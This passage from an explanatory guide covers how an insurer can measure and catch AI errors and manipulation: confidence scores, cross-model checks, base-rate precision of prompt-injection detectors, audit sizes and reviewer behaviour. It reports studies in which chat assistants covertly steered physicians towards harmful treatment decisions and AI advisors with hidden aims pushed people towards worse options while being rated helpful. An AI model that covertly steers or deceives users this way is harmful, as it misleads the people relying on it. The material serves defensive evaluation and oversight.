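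Before using an alteration, the insurer should try it on cases with known answers. Rewriting a question as "Is it false that...?" should reverse the answer, but LAYA-TD's probabilities hardly changed. A check that required a reversal would have flagged about 98% of the model's answers. The insurer should also re-send some requests unchanged, because some models give different answers to the same request. The open models that Zhang and colleagues tested did so on 2% to 9% of rows.

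### Asking independently built models

The insurer can give the same case to another model instead of altering it. This is useful when a supplier provides only a recommendation, with no confidence score. A second model can also assess the first model's answer without producing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested a measure of how low a probability a second language model gives the first model's answer. This measure detected errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

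The Stanford ensemble monitor applies this idea to radiology. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used it to check a commercial system for detecting bleeding in brain scans. They trained five networks with different designs on a public collection of 18,370 scans, then ran all five alongside the commercial system on 2,919 scans from their own institution.

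| | Commercial system wrong | Commercial system right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one network disagreed | 454 | 848 | 1,302 |
| All five agreed | 138 | 1,479 | 1,617 |
| All | 592 | 2,327 | 2,919 |

Reviewing every scan with any disagreement would catch 77% of the errors but require reviewing 45% of the scans. Fang and colleagues used stricter rules. They flagged a scan only if the commercial system reported bleeding and at most two of the five networks agreed, or if it reported no bleeding and none of them agreed.

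The value of these flags depended on how common bleeding was. When bleeding was present in 5% of scans, reviewing the flagged reports of bleeding raised accuracy by 38% relative to the system alone, and the rate of unnecessary reviews was 0.14%. Reviewing the flagged reports of no bleeding raised accuracy by 0.41%, and the rate of unnecessary reviews was 1.4%. These estimates assume that the radiologist corrects every flagged error.

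Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports that the monitor missed the system's error in a "small minority (4%) of cases", which is a share of all scans. The monitor missed 138 of the commercial system's 592 errors, or 23%, which is the more useful figure for someone deciding how much to trust full agreement. Most of the scans with missed errors showed very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled it.

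The method also takes a lot of work to set up for a new task. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) notes that each use needs its own labelled training data. It also reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race.

### When models share their errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake on a two-way decision:

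both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the insurer's system is wrong on 5% of claims and a second model on 10%. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both are wrong on 0.5% of claims, so disagreements between them reveal 90% of the system's errors. If ρ is 0.3, both are wrong on about 2.5% of claims, and disagreements reveal only half of the system's errors. Disagreements reveal none of them if the second model repeats all of the system's errors.

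Gorbett and colleagues tested how often disagreement between two language models exposes errors, using 15 open models that judged whether statements were true. They used two types of simple classifier to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. On average, disagreement exposed only 39% or 43% of the more accurate model's errors, depending on the classifier. Pairing models from different families barely helped. It reduced the share of false statements that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, but the share was slightly higher with the other.

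Adding more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Asking models to judge opposite statements can reveal some shared errors without knowing the correct answer. The insurer could ask each model to judge "the policy covers this claim" and "the policy does not cover this claim". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But this check won't detect the error if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

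Models are especially likely to share errors when the same misleading material reaches all of them, as with the planted note that claimed certainty. A different kind of model may make more independent errors. An insurer with many past claims could train an ordinary statistical classifier on a few verified facts about each claim, so that text hidden in an invoice never reaches it. The classifier might also be more accurate. On the ten public datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, the best such classifiers scored 80.0 on average, while the best language model scored 62.5 without example rows.

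### Choosing among confidence, past cases and altered copies

An insurer can work through the options in this order:

1. **Start with confidence.** It costs almost nothing and suits ordinary errors, provided low scores really do contain more errors in the insurer's own audit.
2. **Add past cases if the store is good enough.** It needs plenty of close cases decided under current rules, and the AI system must not be able to read or change them. This check can catch confident errors.
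3. **Use altered copies for a specific suspicion.** Noisy scans, misleading option names and planted text are good reasons, especially when past cases are scarce. Without such a reason, reviewing more low-confidence claims is usually a better use of the money.
4. **If none of these works, get an independent judgment.** This can come from a separately built model whose errors the insurer has compared with the system's, or from a person. The harp claim should go to a person.

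The insurer can use the 700 audited claims that scored 0.99, which include 16 errors, to test whether running altered copies is worthwhile. Suppose the copies flag 20 of these claims and 2 of the 20 are errors. If a review costs £10 and an error costs £200, the insurer spends £200 on reviews to save £400, so the check saves money if the extra runs cost less than £200. If only 1 of the 20 were an error, the reviews alone would cost as much as the check saved.

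## Working out how many flags will be true

An insurer that knows a check's true-positive and false-positive rates still can't tell how many of its flags will be right. That also depends on the base rate, and manipulation is much rarer than ordinary error. Bayes' rule combines the three numbers:

precision = (base rate × true-positive rate) ÷ [base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

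The numerator is the share of all claims that are bad and are flagged. The denominator is the share of all claims that are flagged for any reason.

Suppose the insurer uses a check that flags 99.43% of manipulated claims and 1.65% of the others, the average rates Wang and colleagues reported for ConfGuard in one set of tests. Of the day's 10,000 claims, 2 are manipulated, and the check flags 2 × 0.9943, or nearly 2. It also flags 9,998 × 0.0165, or about 165, of the others. The others include the 500 accidental errors, which this check isn't designed to detect. So about 2 of the 167 flags are true, a precision of 1.2%.

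For half the flags to be right, the check could raise only about 2 false flags a day. That means a false-positive rate of 2 ÷ 9,998, or 0.02%, which is 83 times lower than 1.65%. Increasing the true-positive rate to 100% would hardly help, because it would add only about one true flag every three months.

Ordinary errors are 250 times as common, so the same rates would give a very different result. This table shows the flags on 10,000 claims at several base rates:

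| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,972 | 83 | 98% |
| 5% (ordinary errors) | 497 | 157 | 76% |
| 1% | 99 | 163 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 165 | 6% |
| 0.02% (manipulation) | 2 | 165 | 1.2% |

Real checks for ordinary errors are weaker than this, but even when a check catches only 70% of errors and flags 5% of sound claims, 42% of its flags are true. The hospital checks were also for fairly common problems, and physicians found about half of the alerts useful.

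The insurer doesn't know its base rate of manipulation, so it should calculate precision for a range of rates. With 1 manipulated claim a day, precision would be 0.6%, and with 10 it would be 5.7%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting such a range and limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks may be more common. If both manipulated claims were among the day's 500 largest, checking only those 500 would leave about 8 false flags and raise precision to nearly 20%. The insurer would then miss any manipulation of smaller claims.

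### The base-rate fallacy and balanced tests

The same arithmetic limits software that detects computer break-ins, as Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The base-rate fallacy is to judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. Suppose a medical test gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Among 10,000 people, the test will usually find the one who is sick, but about 100 healthy people will also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

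The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (August 2000), applies this to a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day. Axelsson assumed 2 intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records, and so treated the day's records as 100,000 events of 10 records each. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would raise 1 false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms would be right. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be right. Axelsson compared published detectors with the 1-in-100,000 target. A few came close, but several had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

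A low base rate also makes the absence of a flag seem more informative than it is. Even if a check missed both of the insurer's manipulated claims, 99.98% of the claims it didn't flag would be free of manipulation.

Many published tests make precision look higher than it would be in use, because attacks make up a far larger share of their inputs than of a real workload. Half of the inputs in Wang and colleagues' tests had a trigger. With 1,000 triggered inputs and 1,000 clean ones, ConfGuard's rates would produce 994 true flags and about 17 false ones, a precision of 98%. The true-positive rate, false-positive rate and AUROC don't depend on the share of attacks, so a reader can take the first two from a balanced test and calculate precision for a realistic base rate.

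Researchers seldom work out how many flags will be true. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that follow an attacker's instructions. In test sets with both attacked and normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues then tested detectors of their own. One had an AUROC of 0.879, a true-positive rate of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. On its nearly balanced test set, about 80% of its flags were right. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of its flags would be right, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At the insurer's base rate, fewer than 0.1% would be right.

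*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found a similar drop in precision for a much stronger prompt-injection detector. Its F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, was above 0.98 on the main test set. The detector's precision would be 89% if one input in ten were an attack, but 7% if one in a thousand were.

A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which harmless cases are in the test. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard to tell from attacks. Shire and Kim's detector wrongly flagged 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public sources. Extra training on artificial examples cut its false-positive rate on similar artificial prompts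 from 48% to 0.1% but left the rate on the public prompts unchanged. An insurer should therefore measure false positives on its own claims, including those easily mistaken for attacks, such as letters that quote the policy's instructions.

Even a test with no false flags may be weak evidence that a detector works. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors raised no false flags on 825 harmless sessions, but that sample rules out only false-positive rates above about 0.4%, which is 20 times the rate the insurer needs. The detector had also learned to recognise wording produced by the software that generated the test data. On sessions from another source, its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance.

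If a supplier calibrated its manipulation scores on a balanced test set, the insurer can correct them for its own mix of claims using odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds in use = odds from the score × (base-rate odds in use ÷ base-rate odds in the test)

A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1 in the balanced test and about 0.0002 at the insurer, so the corrected odds are 99 × 0.0002, or about 0.02, which is a 2% chance of manipulation. A claim would need a score of 0.9998 to have an even chance of being manipulated. This correction assumes that manipulated and ordinary claims each look the same at the insurer as they did in the test.

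### Requiring two checks to agree

The insurer could use a past-case check to narrow down the 167 flags. Suppose this check flags 60% of manipulated claims and 5% of the others, and is independent of the manipulation check. Independence here means that, among claims of the same kind, a flag from one check doesn't make a flag from the other more likely.

If the insurer requires both flags, the 165 false flags fall to 165 × 0.05, or about 8, and the 2 true ones fall to 1.2. Precision rises from 1.2% to nearly 13%. But the insurer now misses 0.8 of the 2 manipulated claims on an average day, whereas the manipulation check alone missed almost none.

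Odds make it easy to add more checks. Each flag multiplies the odds of manipulation by the check's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. That ratio is about 60 for the manipulation check and 12 for the past-case check:

odds after both flags = (2 ÷ 9,998) × 60 × 12 = 0.14, or a chance of nearly 13%

For a flag to have an even chance of being true, the checks' ratios would have to multiply to about 5,000. Adding a third independent check as good as the past-case check would raise precision to 63%, but all three checks would agree on only 36% of manipulated claims.

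Flagging claims that fail either check has the opposite effect. The insurer would get about 657 false flags a day, and precision would fall to 0.3%. This rule is more useful when each check catches attacks that the other misses.

The gain from requiring both flags depends heavily on whether the two checks raise false flags independently. A badly scanned invoice could make the manipulation check raise a false flag and also lead the past-case check to the wrong neighbours. Gorbett and colleagues' formula for shared errors also works for shared false flags, with the two false-positive rates in place of the error rates. The rate of shared false flags can be no higher than the lower of the two rates. At that limit, every claim that the manipulation check wrongly flags also gets a false flag from the past-case check.

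| Correlation between false flags | False flags from both | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 36 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 92 | 1.3% |
| 0.56 (the maximum) | 165 | 0.7% |

At a correlation of 0.3, requiring both flags is hardly more precise than using the manipulation check alone, and it still misses 40% of the manipulated claims.

Correlations that high are realistic. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) rated the severity of 82,332 network traffic records with two methods, a random forest and a comparison with the five most similar past records. The methods were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of the records. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of the records, but both were wrong on 13.4%, a correlation of 0.61. They used the same 30 facts about each record and the same training data. On hospital readmissions, the correlation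 was 0.28. These figures describe wrong ratings rather than false flags, but they show that using a different method doesn't make a check independent.

The insurer can measure the overlap by running both checks on an ordinary day's claims. If the checks are independent, about 9 claims should get both flags. If 90 do, the correlation is close to 0.3, and the insurer should look for a check that uses different information.

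### Trying to miss almost nothing

An insurer might instead accept many reviews to avoid missing attacks. In an October study, *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) at eBay measured how many cases this would send to review. They tested Jev and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifier for prompt injection, on 47,611 inputs. Each detector could allow an input, block it or pass it to a reviewer, the language model GPT-5.5. The researchers sent the most uncertain inputs to the reviewer first, then sent more until the detector and reviewer together missed at most 1% of attacks.

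| Detector | Inputs sent to review | Harmless inputs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 91.9% | 40.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 92.5% | 43.7% |
| Jev | 92.6% | 45.8% |

These shares don't carry over directly to an insurer. Attacks made up 88% of the inputs, so catching 99% of them meant blocking or reviewing at least 87% of all inputs. Lan and colleagues had also set the reviewer to miss as few attacks as possible, and it rejected 98.6% of harmless inputs in the data they used to set it. A human reviewer might have blocked far fewer. The researchers also used the test answers to find the point where 1% of attacks were missed, so a real system couldn't count on hitting it exactly.

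The detectors' confident mistakes are more relevant to the insurer. When Lan and colleagues blocked every input with an attack probability of at least 0.5, Jev missed 65% of the attacks and gave the missed ones an average probability of 16%. The larger Prompt Guard missed 93% and gave them an average of 1%. Reviewing uncertain cases won't catch attacks like these until the review range covers nearly everything. Temperature scaling raised Prompt Guard's average for missed attacks to 29%, but the detector still missed the same ones at the 0.5 cut-off. The scores were also poorly calibrated on this mix of inputs, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.54 for Jev and 0.57 for the larger Prompt Guard after scaling.

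Lan and colleagues also measured how many attacks each model caught when it could flag only 1% of harmless inputs. Jev caught 12.5%, GPT-5.5 caught 8.4%, and the two Prompt Guards caught about 1% each. At Jev's rates, the insurer would get about 100 false flags a day and one true flag every four days, even though Jev's AUROC was 0.871. When comparing products, the insurer should ask for the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less, because AUROC mostly reflects performance at false-positive rates too high for it to use.

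### Ranking claims for a fixed number of reviews

Instead of starting with a threshold, the insurer can start with the number of reviews its staff can do well. Suppose that number is 300 a day. It might keep 50 for a random audit and give the other 250 to the claims with the highest expected loss:

expected loss = chance of error × cost of the error + chance of manipulation × cost of the manipulation

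The chances should come from the insurer's own audits where possible. In this table, the chances of error come from the 1,000 claims that staff decided again, and the chances of manipulation are calculated assuming independent checks. Each row covers only the risk listed in it.

| Claim | Chance | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from both manipulation and past-case checks | 12.6% manipulation | £5,000 | £630 |
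| Confidence of 0.99, very large claim | 2.3% error | £20,000 | £460 |
| Confidence of 0.90, large claim | 7% error | £2,000 | £140 |
| Confidence of 0.70, small claim | 20% error | £200 | £40 |
| Flag from the manipulation check only | 0.5% manipulation | £5,000 | £25 |

Using a confidence threshold, the insurer would have reviewed the £200 claim and accepted the £20,000 one. If some reviews take much longer than others, the insurer can divide each claim's expected loss by the minutes its review takes.

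Ranking also helps decide whether a check with low precision is worth using. If a review costs £10 and stopping a manipulated claim saves £5,000, a flag needs only a 0.2% chance of being right to pay for its review. Reviewing all 167 flags from the manipulation check would cost £1,670 a day and could save nearly £10,000 if staff recognise the manipulated claims. But it would take up two-thirds of the 250 reviews, so the 9 or so claims with both flags should come first.

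A simulation of US food-benefit payments supports combining AI flags with a risk ranking. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, compared ways for states to check cases before paying benefits. In the best approach, reviewers checked the cases flagged by AI first and then the unflagged ones, starting each group with the cases that a statistical model rated riskiest. Using the risk ranking alone cost about seven times as much.

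That advantage depends on the assumed quality of the flags. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of them were right and that checking one took 5 minutes, compared with 10 minutes to search one section of a file. The simulated AI also couldn't detect income that an applicant had never reported. An insurer might come close to 80% precision for simple data-entry errors, but not for manipulation.

McDonnell and colleagues trained a model to rank actual predictions by the estimated chance that a record was more dangerous than its rating suggested. Both of their methods had rated 448 dangerous records as normal. Reviewing the top-ranked 15% of all records would have caught 411 of them. A ranking can therefore find errors even where two methods agree. However, this model was trained on labelled examples of such errors, and an insurer may not have labelled examples of manipulation.

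### Auditing claims that nobody flagged

Reviewing flagged claims shows how many flags are right, but not how many manipulated claims the checks missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that an audit of only the selected cases can't put a useful limit on what the selection left out. To estimate how many manipulated claims were missed, the insurer has to check a random sample of unflagged claims.

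The 50 daily audits are for measurement and catch few bad claims. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) multiplies the reviewer's detection rate by the share of cases reviewed to get the share of bad cases that sampled review catches. If reviewers recognise 85% of the bad claims they see, auditing 50 of 10,000 claims will catch about 0.4% of the bad ones.

US states separate measurement from prevention in this way. According to Chohlas-Wood, state auditors investigate a random sample of food-benefit cases every month, interviewing the recipients again, and the federal government uses the results to estimate each state's error rate. Reviews of selected cases before payment are a separate process.

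For ordinary errors, a small audit can soon give a useful estimate of how many the check misses. With the check that catches 70% of errors, about 150 errors a day remain among 9,174 unflagged claims, or 1.6%. Six days of audits cover 300 claims and should find about 5 errors. The true rate is then probably between 0.5% and 3.8%, or about 50 to 350 missed errors a day. Since the check catches about 350 errors a day, its true-positive rate is then between 50% and 88%. Four months of audits would narrow that range to roughly 65% to 75%.

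The audit will probably find no manipulation. As with very high confidence scores, the insurer can still rule out a given rate *r* with 95% confidence if it audits enough claims without finding any:

claims needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *r*)

| Rate to rule out | Manipulated claims per 10,000 | Claims to audit, with none manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 |
| 0.02% | 2 | 14,978 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 |

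*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same figure, 2,995, for showing that a detector of AI-written text wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 human-written documents.

At 50 audits a day, checking the 15,000 claims needed to rule out a rate of 0.02% takes 300 days. If the audit finds one manipulated claim, the insurer needs to check about 23,700. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the manipulated claims they see, it needs to check about 18,700 even if the audit finds none. The insurer should also set the checks' thresholds and the size of the audit before looking at the results. Stopping as soon as the results look good invalidates the calculation.

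The result would describe the average over those 300 days, and drawing a conclusion about a single day is much harder. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the size of the audit has to grow in proportion to the number of unflagged cases divided by the number of missed ones it must rule out. To be 95% sure that a particular day's 9,833 unflagged claims don't include 2 manipulated ones, the insurer would have to audit about 7,600 of them.

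Even 300 days of clean audits would show only that the manipulation check misses fewer than about 2 manipulated claims a day. If it catches 2 a day, it might still be missing nearly half of all manipulated claims.

The false-positive rate is much easier to measure. The insurer can run the check on 100,000 past claims and count the flags. If the rate is near 1.65%, the check will raise about 1,650 flags, nearly all of them false because manipulation is so rare. At the required rate of 0.02%, it would raise about 20 false flags, few enough for staff to investigate every flag.

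To estimate the true-positive rate, the insurer needs enough of its own manipulated test claims. According to *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, if a check catches all of 29 planted cases, its true-positive rate is at least 90% with 95% confidence. If it catches all of 59, the rate is at least 95% with the same confidence. The insurer needs a separate set of test claims for each kind of manipulation, such as false invoice totals, hidden instructions and altered past cases.

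## Showing flags to the people who decide

A correct flag prevents a wrong decision only if the reviewer recognises the problem. Reviewers miss some bad recommendations and reject some good ones, so they have a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate, like an automatic check.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both rates for 12 people with teaching experience. The participants first scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each one. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points from the originals. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors.

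Participants disagreed with the AI 44% of the time on the 26 planted errors that the researchers analysed, and 10% of the time when its scores were correct. Larger errors were easier to spot. Participants caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

Reviewers with these rates could make the insurer's decisions worse. In the example with a confidence threshold of 0.95, 34 of the 300 flagged claims were errors. The reviewers would correct about 15 of them but wrongly reverse about 27 of the 266 sound recommendations, leaving 46 wrong decisions instead of 34. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

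precision × share of errors caught > (1 − precision) × share of sound recommendations reversed

If reviewers correct 44% of the wrong recommendations they are shown and reverse 10% of the correct ones, review fixes more errors than it introduces only when more than about 19% of flagged recommendations are wrong. An insurer may accept more wrong reversals if the errors it catches are expensive. Its reviewers may also do better than people judging teaching videos, because they can phone a repair garage or look up a payment. The insurer should measure both rates on claims with known answers before assuming that review helps.

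### When the AI misleads the reviewer

Reviewers do much worse when an AI system argues for the wrong decision. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 225 physicians with expertise in intensive care for brain injuries and diseases. The physicians made diagnosis and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with the help of a chat assistant. Without knowing it, each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones.

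| | Steering towards correct options | Steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Clinical experience gave no clear protection against the misleading assistant. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with it, 141 reported nothing unusual. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation. An insurer therefore can't rely on its reviewers to report a manipulated assistant and needs checks that run outside the conversation.

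Satisfaction ratings won't reveal the problem either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people received advice on everyday financial and emotional decisions. AI advisors with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option multiplied the odds that people preferred it by about 5 to 8. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called one of these advisors helpful, and 79% said the same of another that also used established influence tactics.

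General training in AI may not be enough to protect physicians from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version had none.

### Learning from outcomes

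Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians often don't notice that an AI system is faulty, even when they see how its cases turn out. In two experiments with 223 physicians in total, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a treatment and the other half not very sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

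The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with treatment and 20% without it. In the second, the treatment had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Treated: "high" / "low" | Rated effectiveness: "high" / "low" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
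| Treatment works | 89% / 56% | 69.5 / 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Treatment does nothing | 78% / 37% | 67.6 / 47.2 | 0 for both |

Following the labels left physicians with less evidence for judging whether the treatment worked. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 patients labelled "high" and saw about 16 of them recover. Only 6 or 7 of those 30 went untreated, so the physician had few cases from which to learn that patients recovered just as often without treatment.

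The disease was invented and the physicians had no other information about the patients, so deferring to the AI may have been partly reasonable. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the recovery rates should still have affected how the physicians judged the treatment.

If the insurer's reviewers deny nearly every claim that the system marks as suspicious, they too will rarely find out which ones were honest. They would learn more from seeing the random audit's error rate for each type of recommendation than from their own memory of past cases.

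### Whether to show the confidence score

Behzad and colleagues tested what information helps people use AI advice. They asked 272 members of the public to predict whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000. One group worked alone. The others saw predictions from an AI system that was right 80% of the time, in some cases with extra information:

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
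|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. They gained about one or two correct answers out of 40.

Accuracy on similar people was calculated with a decision tree trained on the AI's past mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the AI had been right for the relevant group. This figure comes from the AI's own record, unlike a past-case check. An insurer could use its audits to show a similar figure, such as "right on 82% of similar claims".

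Half of the AI's eight errors in this experiment had a misleadingly high confidence score and a comparably high figure for accuracy on similar cases. On those errors, the odds that people followed the AI were 2.8 times as high when they saw the confidence score as when they saw the prediction alone, and 1.9 times as high when they saw the accuracy figure. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) discusses the experiment and describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the original results don't support that.

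If 80% of people would follow a wrong prediction shown on its own, those odds mean that a misleadingly high confidence score would raise the share to about 92%, and a misleadingly high accuracy figure would raise it to about 88%. Showing either number would help only on the other four errors, where both were suitably low. There the share would fall to about 71% with the confidence score and 69% with the accuracy figure.

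*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Its 184 participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. When right advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence, seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. When this was reversed, the gain was only 2 points. Participants tended to accept wrong advice given with high confidence and reject correct advice given with low confidence. The two conditions used different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

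For ordinary errors, this supports showing a score that the insurer has calibrated on its own claims. But planted text can leave the score high, so showing "0.97" beside a manipulated approval would give the reviewer a reason to accept it. The insurer can still use the score to choose claims for review, and leave it off the screen when the flag is for suspected manipulation.

Using scores to divide decisions between people and an AI may also be more effective than asking people to interpret the scores. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people visual puzzles along with an AI's answer and its probability for every option. The participants were right 60.5% of the time. A rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and kept the person's answer otherwise, would have been right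 69.5% of the time. The researchers calculated this from answers they already had, so the rule still needs a test on new cases.

How an organisation words the system's overall accuracy might matter too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* compared students told that an AI was 80% correct with others told that it was 20% wrong or told nothing about its accuracy. It concluded that a warning about errors made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

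### Letting the reviewer decide first

A reviewer who sees the recommendation first may look for reasons to agree with it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes a researcher who found that both the public and physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before judging for themselves. The effect among physicians was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

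In Dong and colleagues' study, participants scored the videos before they saw the AI's scores. They changed only 21% of their ratings where the researchers had planted an error, so the false scores can't have misled them more often than that. The researchers describe participants as often recognising a problem without revising their own rating. But participants had made those ratings independently of the AI, so keeping one was often the right response to a planted error.

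If an insurer's software applies the AI's recommendation unless the reviewer completes an override form, the reviewer could notice an error and still let it through. It is safer for the software to record the reviewer's own decision first, then show the recommendation and ask for a final decision.

Deciding first also makes people more likely to reject good advice. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people chose an answer before seeing the AI's. For each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, their odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42%. When a reviewer and the system disagree about an expensive claim, the insurer could therefore send it to a second reviewer who hasn't seen either decision.

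The flag can also influence the first decision. If reviewers know that every claim in their queue has a suspicious recommendation, they may guess what the system recommended and choose the opposite. The insurer can mix its 50 random audits with the 250 selected claims and reveal the reason for each flag only after the first decision. Assessing a claim from scratch takes longer, so the insurer might use this procedure only for claims where a mistake would be expensive.

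### What to show with a flag

An explanation can help a reviewer find an error or persuade them to accept it. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed more than 200 people AI answers, some correct with honest explanations and others wrong with persuasive ones. People reported almost the same trust in both. The most effective misleading explanations resembled expert advice, with a neutral tone, citations or statistics, and reasoning suited to the subject. People were more vulnerable when tasks were harder, and more vulnerable in factual subjects such as medicine and business than in mathematics and law.

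Fan and colleagues describe an attack that changes the AI's explanation but not its recommendation. For example, an attacker who controls software between the model and the screen could rewrite the explanation before the reviewer sees it. Checking the confidence score or similar past cases would not reveal this, because neither the recommendation nor the claim has changed.

Cohen and colleagues found that the value of explanations depends on the task. On visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. An explanation then increased people's confidence, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. On questions from a law-school admission test, a language model's explanation helped a great deal:

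| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers | AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 47.5% |

One likely reason is that a law-school question contains everything the reader needs to test the argument. But even with the best type of explanation, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

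This suggests giving reviewers evidence that they can check themselves. "The invoice total on page 2 is £1,500, but the system read £15,000" is more useful than a paragraph defending the denial. The evidence should also match the reason for the flag:

| Reason for the flag | What the insurer could show |
|---|---|
| Low confidence | The most likely options and the documents relevant to each |
| Departure from past cases | The closest claims with each outcome, and how they differ from this one |
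| Different answer on an altered copy | The alteration and both recommendations |
| Suspected planted text | The passage, and any trusted record that contradicts it |

Judgments from other AI models may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

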